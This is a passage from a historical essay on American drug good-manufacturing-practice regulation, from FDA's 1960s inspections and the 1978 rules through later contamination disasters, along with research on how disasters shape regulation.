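Al Barnard, the official who had argued against certifying every drug, said more bluntly that nobody would solve the problem by going back to the idea that "God, motherhood, and the flag constitute GMP", at least if FDA meant to treat the rules as instructions. Junod's history takes its title from this remark. Everyone agrees that a factory should be clean and its staff competent, but an inspector who wants to take a firm to court needs to know how clean the factory had to be and how the firm was supposed to prove it.

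The vagueness was partly unavoidable because the same regulations had to cover headache tablets, injectable drugs and ointments, made in plants of every size. A detailed rule for cleaning a tablet press would be useless to a company that filled glass ampoules. FDA updated the regulations in 1971 but did not replace them until 1978. In the meantime, inspectors had to work out much of what the law required by visiting factories.

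### Inspectors who stayed for months

So many companies had trouble with the new rules that FDA started the Intensified Drug Inspection Program. Inspectors stayed in each plant for long periods, as Barnard had proposed, and some inspections lasted nearly a year. One former official told Junod that the mission was "to inspect them into compliance" or, if that was impossible, to put the firm out of business.

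FDA also began to test its new power in court. Arthur Beebe, who had been an inspector in the 1950s, helped develop the first case in which a court granted an injunction solely because of GMP violations. The injunction barred the company from distributing any of its more than 160 drugs until it showed that it was making them properly.

Gerald Vince, who coordinated the inspection program, worked on what he believed was the first seizure of a drug solely for GMP violations. He remembered "a lot of nervousness" among FDA's drug experts and lawyers, who did not know whether the courts would accept a case based only on how a company worked. The case concerned a product called White Quadrisect. The company appealed, and the federal appeals court in Chicago ruled against it in 1973, more than ten years after Congress created the power FDA was using.

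The officials who ran these inspections disagreed about whether FDA had gone too far. Vince thought the program was "probably the right thing to do", because of the marginal firms he had seen, but he also thought FDA had overreacted. Inspectors spent too long in plants that were already acceptable, looking for minor faults that managers might have been about to fix anyway. The program was also expensive, since many of the plants were in towns where FDA had no office.

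Paul Hile, who remembered when FDA left companies to work out the law for themselves, was concerned that the agency took on the responsibility of "telling them how to run their business" when it placed inspectors inside factories for months. He thought nobody at FDA had noticed this shift at the time. A company that has followed an inspector's advice can also blame the inspector when something goes wrong.

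Beebe worried more about leniency. He disliked FDA's later habit of letting a firm correct its violations, sometimes two or three times, before the agency acted, because a firm that broke the rules kept its advantage over honest competitors until it was caught and corrected. Yet he also complained that too many drug inspectors "think they're God" and enforced their own reading of the rules without judgement. The two complaints are compatible, because an agency can be slow to punish serious offenders and still be petty about small mistakes.

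Many inspectors also lacked the necessary knowledge. Vince admitted that when automated laboratory instruments arrived in the 1960s, he did not know how to judge whether a company was using them properly. FDA responded by sending some of its laboratory staff along on inspections. Vince thought this worked well, but the agency then largely abandoned it for about twenty years.

All these accounts are recollections recorded decades later by people who had careers in the system they described. None compares the quality of drugs before and after the program. They are good evidence of what FDA did and how its officials felt about it, but they cannot show how many patients the long inspections protected.

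### The 1978 rules and the argument over their force

FDA proposed a complete rewrite of its regulations in February 1976. It allowed 120 days for comments, twice the usual period, and received about 2,000 pages from 168 respondents. Most manufacturers accepted many of the proposals and objected to others. Some, especially smaller firms, said the changes would cost more than they were worth and would not improve drugs. FDA published the final rules in September 1978, and they took effect in March 1979.

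Several of the arguments were about how exact the rules should be. Manufacturers wanted FDA to say what they had to achieve and leave the method to them. One commenter objected to a rule that workers must sign for their work, since initials or an identifying number would show equally well who had done it. FDA replied that with few exceptions the rules already left the method to manufacturers, and that it had specified one only where past problems made uniformity necessary. Companies also objected that the proposal required procedures "to prevent" contamination, when a written procedure can't prevent anything unless someone follows it. In many places, FDA changed the wording to "designed to prevent."

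FDA insisted on written procedures, although some companies thought it excessive to have them for cleaning all their equipment. FDA answered that it was not enough for employees to "know their jobs", because an experienced worker may be absent without warning and a less experienced one may have to take over.

The most important dispute was about legal force. The industry argued that FDA could issue only interpretive rules, which state the agency's view of what the law means. FDA said that the new rules were substantive, meaning that they were law themselves. Suppose FDA takes a company to court for not having a second person check the weighing of ingredients. If the rule is interpretive, FDA must bring expert witnesses to testify that good manufacturers make this check, and the company can bring its own experts to testify that its single-person system is just as good. If the rule is substantive,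 FDA only has to show that the company skipped the check. The company can still argue that the rule is invalid, for example because it is arbitrary, but not that its own method was good enough.

Many of the companies relied on the Senate committee's report of July 1962, which said that the regulations would be interpretive. That report described a draft that Congress did not pass. FDA pointed out that the committee had removed the provision for interpretive regulations a month after the report, at Kennedy's request.

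Opponents of binding rules also argued that such rules were unnecessary because a few large companies made most of the country's drugs, FDA inspected them often, and they had few recalls. FDA replied that the number of firms already in compliance was irrelevant. It needed binding rules for the cases where a firm did not comply, so that the government and the courts would not have to bear the burden of a new debate between experts each time. Although the duty to follow GMP had been in the statute for sixteen years by then, FDA noted that it had avoided this burden in the preceding years only because it had concentrated on work other than enforcing drug GMP.

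Some commenters worried that individual managers would become criminals over technical violations. The law allowed this in principle. FDA cited two Supreme Court decisions, from 1943 and 1975, under which the government need not prove that a responsible person intended to break the law. FDA replied that a violation would not necessarily lead to prosecution, and that it often tolerated minor violations. This might not reassure a manager much, since it depends on the judgment of the same inspectors that Beebe complained about.

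In August 1979, two trade associations, the National Association of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers and the National Pharmaceutical Alliance, sued for a ruling that FDA had no authority to issue substantive manufacturing rules. In *National Ass'n of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers v. Food & Drug Administration* (1980), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York dismissed their complaint. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reviewed the legislative history in detail and upheld the dismissal in 1981. After that, there was little doubt that a company broke the law if it violated one of these rules.

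### What "current" means

The associations had already filed a second lawsuit, this one challenging the content of the rules. They argued, among other things, that "current" good practice must mean what most of the industry does. The same district court rejected this argument in *Nat. Ass'n of Pharmaceutical Mfrs. v. Dept. of Hlth* (1984). Judge Lasker wrote that the associations' reading would leave the requirements "in the hands of the manufacturers" and tend to freeze the development of better methods.

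The court instead accepted FDA's reading that a practice is current if someone in the industry has shown that it is feasible and valuable for assuring drug quality, even if most companies have not adopted it. FDA said it had included a practice only if its benefits were also worth the cost.

FDA can raise the standard only as far as the best firms have already gone. Suppose three of forty tablet makers start using a device that weighs every tablet and rejects the bad ones. If the device works and is affordable, FDA can require the other thirty-seven to do something equivalent. If none of the forty uses anything like it, FDA cannot call it current practice, however good the idea is.

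The court, like Judge Hand in the tugboat case, refused to let common practice set the standard, but FDA can act before a loss occurs.

The word "current" in the statute does not by itself keep the written regulations up to date. FDA admitted in 1978 that many of its rules were no longer current, and replacing them had taken more than two years from proposal to publication. The statute partly makes up for this delay, because a drug is adulterated if its maker departs from current good practice, even where no regulation mentions the point. But FDA then has to go back to using experts to prove what good practice is.

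### Whether a company can obey a vague rule

The associations also argued that words such as "adequate", "appropriate", "sufficient" and "suitable" made the rules too vague to obey. One rule required written procedures for handling ingredients and containers "in sufficient detail", and the associations asked how a company could know it had written enough. If FDA could always demand more, they argued, it could prosecute anyone it liked. The objection was serious because people can go to prison for breaking these rules.

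The district court answered by following *United States v. Bel-Mar Laboratories*, a 1968 decision that had upheld the statute itself against the same objection. The judge in that case reasoned that the law demands only what is needed to assure that drugs are safe and reliable. A manufacturer can use this goal to work out what a word like "adequate" requires. A cleaning procedure is detailed enough, for instance, if a trained worker who follows it leaves no residue of the last drug to contaminate the next one. The government also pointed out that the associations themselves had asked FDA to put phrases such as "if necessary" and "appropriate criteria" into the rules, because exact rules would have been harder to comply with.

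These answers show that a company acting in good faith can usually work out what to do. They are less convincing on how it can know in advance what a particular inspector will accept. Richard Williams, who left FDA in 1962 to work for the drug company Richardson-Merrell, told an interviewer that many inspectors could not answer his questions about the GMP rules, which he thought they should have known by heart. So a flexible rule moves some of the uncertainty from the text to the inspector, and it works well only if inspectors are well trained. FDA could have reduced the uncertainty by publishing model forms, as one commenter suggested in 1976, but it declined, saying firms varied too much for the forms to help most of them.

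### Why some manufacturers wanted strict enforcement

Williams nonetheless strongly supported the rules. He had joined Richardson-Merrell after its troubles with thalidomide and another drug, MER-29, and he spent much of his later career introducing GMP in the company's plants around the world. Junod reports that he told his interviewer he always favoured strict FDA enforcement. "It was good for my company," he said, because the company was trying to comply strictly and hoped its competitors would have to do the same.

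A second check on each weighing, a laboratory and a quality department all cost money. Patients cannot tell by looking at a tablet whether its maker paid for them, so a careful company cannot easily charge more for the extra care. A competitor that skips these steps can sell the same drug more cheaply, usually without anything going wrong, which puts pressure on the careful company to cut its own costs. FDA can remove that pressure by requiring every company to take the same steps.

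Careful companies also stood to lose when a careless one poisoned somebody, because patients might stop trusting medicines in general. Eastland made a similar argument to the Senate in August 1962. He said responsible manufacturers depended on the confidence of doctors and the public, so maintaining high standards was in their own interest. He added that their practices would give the government a ready basis for acting against "any substandard operator".

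The same interest can be less admirable, because a uniform rule raises a small company's costs per tablet more than a large one's. A large company spreads the cost of a laboratory over millions of tablets, while a small one has to recover it from far fewer. This may be one reason why smaller firms objected most strongly to the 1976 proposals. Kefauver had started the investigation that led to the law to increase competition and lower prices, but the provisions most directly aimed at prices were dropped from his bill, and the manufacturing clause that stayed in may have made it harder for small, cheap producers to survive. Some of these producers, by Vince's account, were firms that nobody should have been buying medicines from.

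People who wanted strict enforcement did not always want FDA to have more power, either. Many of the manufacturers who commented in 1976 supported good manufacturing practice in general but did not want the detailed rules to be binding. Williams spoke for one large company that had already paid for its controls, and such companies gain the most when FDA makes everyone else pay for them too.

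## How later failures changed the code

Contaminated medicines kept killing people after good manufacturing practice became law. In some cases the code had no rule against the danger, in others nobody enforced the rule, and in others the code did not apply to the manufacturer. Several cases below involve more than one of these faults.

### Contaminated drips in American hospitals

Hospitals give sugar and salt solutions through a drip into a vein, so any bacteria in the bottle go straight into the patient's blood. In late 1970, American hospitals began to report blood infections with two unusual bacteria, one known mainly for causing plant disease. The affected hospitals all used fluids from Abbott Laboratories, which made about 45 percent of the country's supply, according to CDC's *Nosocomial Bacteremias Associated with Intravenous Fluid Therapy* (1971, reprinted with a commentary in 1997).

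The trouble came from a new bottle cap, which Abbott began introducing in about March 1970. It had a synthetic liner in place of a natural rubber disc that happened to inhibit these two organisms. Spilled sugar solution fed the bacteria in Abbott's factories, and as the bottles cooled after sterilisation, the caps drew in some of the bacteria. A nurse who unscrewed a cap, added a drug and screwed the cap back on could then transfer the bacteria to the fluid.

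*Nationwide epidemic of septicemia caused by contaminated intravenous products* (Rhame, Mackel and colleagues, 1976) reported 378 patients in 25 hospitals. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported 412 cases from the same number of hospitals, 50 of which involved deaths. FDA officials cautioned that these deaths were associated with the fluids but not proven to result from them. Most hospitals never investigated, and the 1997 commentary cites estimates of 2,000 to 8,000 infections nationwide.

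The official sterility test would have missed 98 percent of lots in which one bottle in a hundred was contaminated. Abbott also took its samples straight after sterilisation, before several production steps in which the bottles could pick up bacteria. In January 1971 FDA examined the sterility testing procedures and control records at both of Abbott's plants and found nothing wrong. Inspectors returned in March and looked at the factories more broadly. At the North Carolina plant, the water used to cool sterilised bottles had far exceeded Abbott's own bacterial limit on at least 25 occasions, and nobody had ever cleaned the air supply system. At the Illinois plant, inspectors listed 147 questionable conditions and practices.

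FDA and CDC did not ask for a recall at first, because they were unsure whether other companies could replace so much fluid. On March 13 they told hospitals how to handle the bottles more safely. Infections continued, and on March 22 FDA requested a recall. By the end of the month, CDC knew of no patient who had fallen ill after March 22.

FDA had nearly taken Abbott to court two years earlier. In 1969 Abbott recalled 70 products because of hairline cracks in its bottles and a worn capping machine, and inspectors found several departures from GMP at the Illinois plant. FDA's Chicago office recommended an injunction. But an FDA glass specialist thought most of the cracks were not critical, which left only the question of whether Abbott's way of buying and inspecting glass met the GMP rules. Abbott said it set the industry's standards in this area, and FDA dropped the case because it lacked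 the evidence to refute this. FDA later wanted the 1978 regulations to be binding partly to avoid such arguments.

So FDA had a rule that it could not enforce and that contained little about these products. FDA told GAO that its general GMP regulations were inadequate for large-volume fluids. The lack of a specific standard became a problem in 1972 at Cutter Laboratories, the company from the polio vaccine case. FDA had found that Cutter did not control the bacteria in the water that cooled its bottles in Chattanooga, and suggested that it stop production. Cutter kept producing and asked FDA what standard the water had to meet. The industry had no standard, and the regulations gave no figure. FDA replied that the water must be sterile. By the following spring, hospitals had associated four deaths and nine injuries with Cutter's fluids, and the plant closed for 18 months of repairs.

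In June 1976, FDA proposed separate GMP regulations for large-volume fluids. It never finalised them, but its general regulations of 1978 did require firms to validate their sterilisation processes.

Abbott pleaded no contest to one misdemeanour and paid a fine of $1,000 plus costs. Few patients won their lawsuits, because they had to prove that they had received fluid from a contaminated lot and hospitals had seldom recorded the lot numbers.

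### Devonport

Five patients died at Devonport Hospital in Plymouth, England, between February 29 and March 2, 1972, after receiving contaminated dextrose solution from Evans Medical. The firm had recalled 150,000 bottles of a similar fluid in 1966, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, 1972). In *Intravenous Infusion of Contaminated Dextrose Solution*, Meers, Calder and colleagues attributed at least four of the deaths to shock from bacterial toxins.

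The government appointed a committee under the lawyer C. M. Clothier. It found that air trapped in the steriliser had kept the lower bottles from getting hot enough, and that the operators had ignored a temperature recorder that showed the problem. The committee blamed "human failings at Evans Medical, ranging from simple carelessness to poor management". It also criticised the widespread belief that sterilising fluids was an easy job for unskilled workers. Sir Keith Joseph, the minister responsible, admitted to Parliament that he would have said the same.

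Before the deaths, Britain already had a GMP guide with three pages on sterile products, but it was only advisory. Parliament had also passed a suitable law, the Medicines Act, in 1968 after thalidomide. But when Joseph presented the committee's findings in July 1972, he said that licensing under the Act would "shortly come into force" (Hansard, 1972), and the new medicines inspectorate had only just started work.

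The changes afterwards were quick and modest. Joseph's department sent manufacturers extracts on good practice from the committee's report and asked hospitals that made their own fluids to check their methods against the guide. Some hospitals had to buy fluids elsewhere until they improved. John Turner recalls, in a reader's comment on the British medicines regulator's blog post *Quality Culture* (MHRA, 2019), that by 1974 the guide's section on sterile products had grown to seven pages and the inspectorate had grown from about 8 inspectors to 16.

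### Tylenol

In the autumn of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Extra-Strength Tylenol, an over-the-counter painkiller. Somebody had opened the capsules, added cyanide and put the packages back on shop shelves. Better factory controls would not have helped. The packaging met every FDA requirement of the time, according to FDA's *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-The-Counter Human Drug Products* (1994), because none of them dealt with tampering.

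FDA issued a packaging rule on November 5, about five weeks after the deaths. It required most non-prescription drugs to have packaging that would visibly show if anyone had opened it. FDA could move this fast because it did not need a new law. It relied on the cGMP clause of 1962, which it read as covering the design of containers and packages. It also helped that manufacturers could already buy film wrappers, blister packs and shrink bands.

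Capsules made of two hard gelatin halves were still easy to pull apart, and three more people died in 1986. In 1989 FDA amended the rule to require two protective features on the packaging, unless the manufacturer sealed each capsule. Then in 1991 two people in Washington State died after taking capsules containing cyanide from packages of Sudafed, a cold remedy. The packaging had worked as intended, in that the tampering was visible. Someone had cut the foil, the lot numbers did not match, and the fake capsules were too large and had no brand name on them, but the victims had not noticed.

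FDA considered banning hard capsules but decided they were too useful, partly because some drugs don't work well as tablets. Under FDA's *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-the-Counter Human Drug Products* (1998), manufacturers had to seal all of these capsules and describe packages as "tamper-evident" instead of "tamper-resistant", to remind customers to check for tampering. Two commenters objected that most firms already sealed their capsules. FDA answered that a poisoner could use the remaining unsealed ones as substitutes. The first version of the rule had taken five weeks, and this one came more than seven years after the deaths that prompted it.

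### Heparin

Manufacturers extract heparin from pig intestines. It stops blood from clotting, and dialysis and heart surgery depend on it. In late 2007 and early 2008, American patients who had received heparin from Baxter, one of the two main suppliers, began to have severe allergic reactions and sudden drops in blood pressure. By April 2008 the FDA had counted 81 reports of deaths in patients with such symptoms, though it could not show that heparin had caused each death.

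The active ingredient came from a plant in Changzhou, China, which bought crude heparin from smaller Chinese suppliers. Somewhere along this chain, the heparin was contaminated with oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a cheap substance that does not occur in nature. Pig disease had made heparin scarce and expensive, and FDA suspected that someone had added the substance for profit, but investigators never established who.

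The standard test measured how well a sample prevented clotting. The contaminant also prevents clotting, so adulterated heparin passed. A careful company could have followed the official test and still shipped a dangerous drug. In 2008, the FDA and the organisation that sets American drug standards introduced tests that could distinguish heparin from the contaminant.

Inspection had also failed. FDA had approved the Changzhou plant as a supplier without visiting it, because staff had confused it with a similarly named plant. The small workshops that processed the pig intestines were, in practice, outside the American code. The statute's cGMP clause applied to active ingredients, but the detailed 1978 regulations covered only finished medicines, and American inspectors were unlikely to visit the workshops.

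This weakness was known by 2001, when the compliance consultant Barbara Immel wrote in *A Brief History of the GMPs* (*Pharmaceutical Technology*) that 70 to 80 percent or more of the active ingredients in American medicines came from abroad, where manufacturing standards might be lower. FDA had published draft guidance in 1998 for makers of active ingredients.

The Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act became law in July 2012. It states that cGMP includes managing the risks of raw materials and establishing that they are safe. A company that sells a finished drug therefore breaks the law if it does not control its suppliers, even where FDA cannot easily reach them. The Act also treats a drug as adulterated if its factory refuses or delays an inspection, and it replaced the fixed two-year interval for inspecting American plants with a schedule based on risk. Earlier bills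 with similar aims had stalled, but this one also renewed the fees that drug companies pay FDA, and Congress had to pass it before the old fees expired.

### Compounding pharmacies

A compounding pharmacy mixes medicines to order, such as a liquid version of a drug for a child who cannot swallow tablets. State pharmacy boards traditionally supervised this work. In 1997 Congress exempted compounded drugs from cGMP if the pharmacy met certain conditions, chiefly that it made them for individual patients with prescriptions. The exemption makes sense for a pharmacist who prepares one bottle, but it is much harder to defend for a business that makes thousands of vials of an injectable drug, as some pharmacies were doing by the 2000s.

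People had died from their products for years:

| Year | Product | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Steroid injections from a California pharmacy, contaminated with bacteria | 3 deaths |
| 2002 | Steroid injections from a South Carolina pharmacy, contaminated with a fungus | 5 infections, 1 death |
| 2005 | Heart surgery solution used in Virginia, contaminated with bacteria | 3 deaths |
| 2011 | Intravenous nutrition from an Alabama pharmacy, contaminated with bacteria | 19 infections, 9 deaths |

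None of these outbreaks led to a federal law. In 2007 three senators circulated a draft bill to give the FDA more power over compounding, but pharmacists' groups opposed it and nobody formally introduced it. Each outbreak was small and fairly local, and state officials could treat it as the fault of one bad pharmacy.

In September 2012 a doctor in Tennessee reported a patient with fungal meningitis, an infection around the brain and spinal cord. The patient had been injected for back pain with a steroid from the New England Compounding Center (NECC) in Massachusetts. The South Carolina outbreak ten years earlier had involved the same steroid. NECC had shipped more than 17,000 vials from three contaminated lots. CDC eventually counted 753 infections in 20 states and 64 deaths, and federal prosecutors later put the death toll above 100.

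Congress afterwards argued mainly about whether NECC was outside the code or FDA had failed to enforce it. FDA commissioner Margaret Hamburg said the agency's authority over compounders was limited and unclear. Her claim had some basis, because the Supreme Court had struck down the 1997 law's restrictions on advertising in 2002, and federal appeals courts then disagreed about whether the rest of the provision was still valid. Her critics on the House committee pointed out that FDA had inspected NECC in 2002 after patients had fallen ill, and had sent it a warning letter in 2006. NECC was also shipping drugs in bulk without genuine prescriptions for individual patients, so it did not meet the conditions of the exemption. The critics have the better case on NECC itself, since FDA could at least have tried to stop it. But regulators that expect to lose in court often leave cases to others, and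 FDA left much of this one to Massachusetts.

Congress passed the Drug Quality and Security Act in November 2013, 14 months after the first report. The act created a new category, the outsourcing facility, for compounders that make sterile drugs in bulk without individual prescriptions. These facilities must follow cGMP, report serious side effects and accept FDA inspections. Registration is voluntary, however, and a pharmacy that does not register stays mainly under state supervision. It may not legally supply drugs without prescriptions, but the law still depends on someone checking that it complies.

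### The poison of 1937 returns

Diethylene glycol, the solvent in Elixir Sulfanilamide, still kills children. Syrup makers dissolve their drugs in harmless liquids such as glycerin and propylene glycol. Diethylene glycol and its relative ethylene glycol look much the same and cost less, so a dishonest trader can sell them as the harmless ones. An inexpensive laboratory test can detect them.

In 2022 about 70 children in The Gambia died of kidney failure. The World Health Organization (WHO) found the two poisons in syrups from Maiden Pharmaceuticals, an Indian company. The Indian government said its own tests of samples from the same products found neither. In Indonesia more than 200 children died the same year after a chemical trader passed off industrial ethylene glycol as propylene glycol and local drug makers used it without proper testing. In Uzbekistan syrup from another Indian company,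 Marion Biotech, killed 68 children, according to prosecutors who later prosecuted 23 people over the deaths.

After the deaths abroad, India began requiring in June 2023 that a government laboratory test cough syrups before export. Syrups sold inside India did not need this test. In the autumn of 2025, more than 20 young children, most of them in the state of Madhya Pradesh, died after taking Coldrif, a cough syrup from a small company in Tamil Nadu. A state laboratory found that it contained 48.6 percent diethylene glycol, while the usual limit is 0.1 percent. As with Winthrop's tablets, a test of almost any bottle would have revealed the contamination.

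The code applied to the Indian companies. India's GMP rules are in Schedule M of its Drugs Rules, and Vajiram & Ravi's *Schedule M of Drugs and Cosmetics Rules* dates them to 1988, with a last amendment in 2005. Firms already had a duty to test their ingredients. The main failure was enforcement, which in India falls largely to the states.

The government nevertheless rewrote the schedule and published the new version on December 28, 2023. It brings Indian rules closer to WHO's. The additions include a formal quality system, regular reviews of each product's quality, and validation of equipment, according to GMP Publishing. Large manufacturers had to comply from June 28, 2024. Smaller ones could apply for an extension to the end of 2025, so the Coldrif deaths occurred while many small factories were still working towards the new standard. The extension did not excuse Coldrif's manufacturer,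 because the old schedule was still in force.

The extension affected a large part of the industry. India Briefing reported about 8,500 small and medium-sized units, of which only around 2,000 held a WHO GMP certificate. In November 2025, after the Coldrif deaths, the central regulator ordered the states to inspect every drug factory (MedBound Times, *Centre Sets Jan 1 Deadline for States to Ensure Pharma Firms Meet*, 2025). Thousands of small manufacturers were still struggling to meet the rules as the deadline approached, but the health ministry was not inclined to extend the deadline again (Koul, *Health ministry unlikely to extend Schedule M GMP deadline for MSME pharma*).

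The revised Schedule M has applied to every drug factory in India since January 1, 2026, with no extension in force, according to Laafon's compliance tracker, *CDSCO Revised Schedule M* (2026). State inspectors, who were also responsible for enforcing the old schedule, are now checking factories against the new one.

### How long each rule took

The table below covers the drug cases in this and the two preceding sections. The last column gives the time from the first year of harm to the year of the detailed rule, or of the statute if Congress changed the law and no separate rule followed. For the elixir and the Winthrop tablets, the detailed rule is the first general GMP regulation, from 1963. FDA's earlier controls in response to the Winthrop case are not counted because they covered only new drugs, although *Time Line*, a chronology of American drug regulation, describes that response as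 the beginning of GMP.

| Harm | First official control | Statute | Detailed regulation | Years elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Antitoxin and smallpox vaccine, 1901 | Federal licences, 1902 | 1902 | 1903 | 2 |
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | Safety review of new drugs, 1938 | 1938 | 1963 | 26 |
| Winthrop tablets, 1940–41 | Questions in new drug applications, from 1941 | 1962 | 1963 | 23 |
| Cutter polio vaccine, 1955 | Revised requirements, 1955 | 1902 Act, already in force | 1955 | Under 1 |
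| Thalidomide, link found 1961 | Controls on experimental drugs, 1962 | 1962 | 1963 | 2 |
| Intravenous fluids, US, 1970–71 | Special production rules for Abbott, 1971 | 1962 law, already in force | 1978, general rules only | 8 |
| Intravenous fluids, Devonport, 1972 | Advice to makers and hospitals, 1972 | 1968 Act, already passed | Longer guide by 1974, not binding | 2 |
| Tylenol, 1982 | Packaging rule, 1982 | 1962 law, already in force | 1982 | Under 1 |
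| Heparin, 2007–08 | New tests, 2008 | 2012 | Existing cGMP rules | 5 |
| Compounded drugs, 2001–11 | Recalls and local inspections | None until 2013 | Existing cGMP rules, from 2013 | 12 |
| NECC injections, 2012 | Recall and closure, 2012 | 2013 | Existing cGMP rules | 1 |
| Indian syrups, 2022 | Tests before export, 2023 | 1940 Act, already in force | Published 2023, binding on all firms 2026 | 1 to publish, 4 to bind all |

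## When a disaster produces a rule, and how good the rule is

Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, call it a commonplace among scholars that new regulation follows a crisis, tragedy or scandal. The evidence supports a weaker form of this claim, that a disaster changes when a rule arrives and what it contains, much better than the strong form, that disasters cause rules.

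### Problems, proposals and politics

In the late 1970s the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed officials, lobbyists and congressional staff in Washington to find out why some ideas reach the government's agenda while others wait for decades. His book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three largely separate processes. People come to see some condition as a problem. Specialists in agencies, universities and trade groups work on proposals, often for years before anyone asks for them. Politics changes for its own reasons, such as an election or a shift in the public mood. Kingdon called the moment when all three come together a policy window, and a new law becomes likely then. Windows close quickly, so people with a favourite proposal keep it ready and attach it to whichever problem comes along.

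So the proposal need not fit the problem. For example, the 1962 manufacturing clause did not address what had gone wrong with thalidomide. The same law also required evidence that a drug works, although, as *New Rules for New Drugs* points out, efficacy was not an issue in the thalidomide case.

Thomas Birkland applied this idea to disasters in *After Disaster* (1997). He defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or suggests that worse could follow, and that affects a particular place or group. Officials and the public also learn of it at about the same time, so an industry cannot settle the matter quietly first. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, largely through congressional hearings. Earthquakes led to more discussion of prevention than hurricanes did, which he attributed to the seismologists and engineers who had organised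 around earthquake safety and had proposals to offer. There was hardly any such group for hurricanes, and Congress mostly talked about relief.

The Winthrop poisonings fit Birkland's definition badly, because the company knew long before the public did and many of the deaths looked like pneumonia.

### The bill that waited five years

The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 is a useful test because the bill existed long before the elixir deaths, so we can compare its text before and after them. Cavers gives the fullest account of the bill's politics in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. He was a law professor who had helped draft the first version, and he admitted that this made him a biased judge.

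Senator Royal Copeland of New York introduced that version in June 1933 and later admitted that he had not read all of it first. The bill met strong opposition. Food and drug firms were so widespread that every member of the House had some in his district that the bill would affect. Publishers feared losing advertising revenue, and most newspapers ignored the bill. Cavers counted only one front-page story about it in the New York Times in five years, which reported a disturbance in the Senate galleries.

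Yet Cavers thought there was seldom reason to doubt that some law would pass. Manufacturers depended on the goodwill of consumers, and defeating the bill might have suggested that they could not withstand regulation. They tried to narrow the bill instead. Makers of branded remedies, including Vicks and Listerine, wanted to stop FDA from seizing a misbranded product in many places at once. Apple growers, whose fruit carried residues of lead and arsenic sprays, wanted judges to be able to overrule the government's limits on poisons. The Federal Trade Commission lobbied to keep its own control over advertising. The Senate passed the bill in 1935 and again in March 1937. The House had not acted on the second version when the elixir began to kill people that autumn.

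Cavers credits the deaths directly with one new provision, the safety review of new drugs before sale, which no earlier bill had contained. He wrote that the disaster could quite possibly have happened even if Congress had passed one of those bills, although FDA would have had a better legal ground for seizing the elixir. FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of its official history, lists what the agency had wanted since the early 1930s, including food standards, a ban on false claims for drugs, and a clearer right to inspect factories. The list does not mention safety review. The 1933 drafters had kept the existing system, in which FDA looked for violations after the event, and Cavers believed that Congress would not have accepted licensing. In May 1938 the Senate passed, without debate, a bill for advance clearance of new drugs.

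The new-drug provision also contained the requirement for adequate manufacturing controls, so that requirement came from the elixir deaths too.

The deaths did not weaken the bill's opponents on other subjects. In March 1938 Congress left control of advertising with the Federal Trade Commission. On June 1 the House passed a version of the bill with a provision that gave the apple growers part of what they wanted. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Agriculture, had warned that keeping the old law would be better than enacting the bill with that provision, but in Cavers's words, "apples outweighed arguments". Ten days after the House vote, negotiators from the two chambers softened the provision, and the bill became law.

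Someone also had to connect the deaths with a remedy. According to MDDUS's *Drugs that will take little lives*, Wallace's official report on the elixir included a letter and photograph from the Nidiffer family, who had lost a child, and presented the episode as an avoidable tragedy that required a change in the law. Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy* summarises *Reputation and Power*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's history of FDA, as documenting how the agency's officials worked to exploit opportunities to expand their influence. Officials could equally have treated the elixir as one firm's blunder, and the law might then have required only a toxicity warning on labels.

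Ballentine writes that most of the arguments over the law had been resolved by 1937 and that the deaths "hastened" its enactment. The Senate had already passed the bill twice, and it would probably have become law within a few years anyway, but with no safety review and no requirement for manufacturing controls.

### Votes in Congress after five environmental disasters

*Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts* (Kahn, 2007) tests whether disasters shock politicians into supporting regulation. It covers five: the toxic waste dump at Love Canal in New York State, the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the gas leak at Bhopal in India, and the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Kahn used 380 environmental votes in the House of Representatives between 1973 and 2002 that the League of Conservation Voters, a campaign group, had selected as important. Fifteen of them concerned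 one of the five disasters and took place soon after it. He compared each member's votes on those fifteen with the same member's votes on other environmental bills in the same year. If disasters do increase support for regulation, members should have voted for it more often on the disaster bills.

On average, they were 5.4 percentage points less likely to vote for it. They were also about two points more likely to miss the vote, perhaps to avoid offending either side.

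Kahn's explanation is that committed environmentalists proposed more ambitious bills than usual after a disaster. The average sponsor of a disaster bill had voted for the environmental position 73 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for sponsors of other bills. When Kahn allowed for sponsors' records in the votes up to 1998, the remaining difference was less than one point and statistically indistinguishable from zero. A sponsor's record is only a rough measure of how strict a bill is, but the explanation is plausible.

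Support also varied widely around the average. It rose by 15 points on the Love Canal bills and fell by 27 on the Chernobyl bills. A member who took no money from corporations was nearly 6 points more likely to support a disaster bill than other environmental bills, and every extra tenth of campaign funds that came from corporations lowered that figure by 7.5 points. In 1975 and 1987, the House voted on making the nuclear industry liable for more of the cost of an accident. Of the members who voted both times, 25 switched from supporting the change to opposing it and only 5 switched the other way, although Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both happened between the two votes.

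Disasters seem to affect which bills reach a vote more than how a given member votes on a hard question. The results above could miss this effect, because the League chose contested votes and left out most of the lopsided ones. For example, the data do not include the House's 375 to 5 vote for an oil spill liability bill after the Exxon Valdez spill. Congress had been deadlocked over such a law since 1975, and some supporters had predicted that only a catastrophic spill would break the deadlock. Hearings on nuclear accidents, oil spills and hazardous waste also rose sharply after the relevant disasters.

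Attention to a disaster fades. Witnesses and members mentioned Three Mile Island in 52 hearings of the Congress sitting at the time of the accident, but in 3 hearings of the Congress that began eight years later. Newspaper coverage of the disasters fell to almost nothing within three years.

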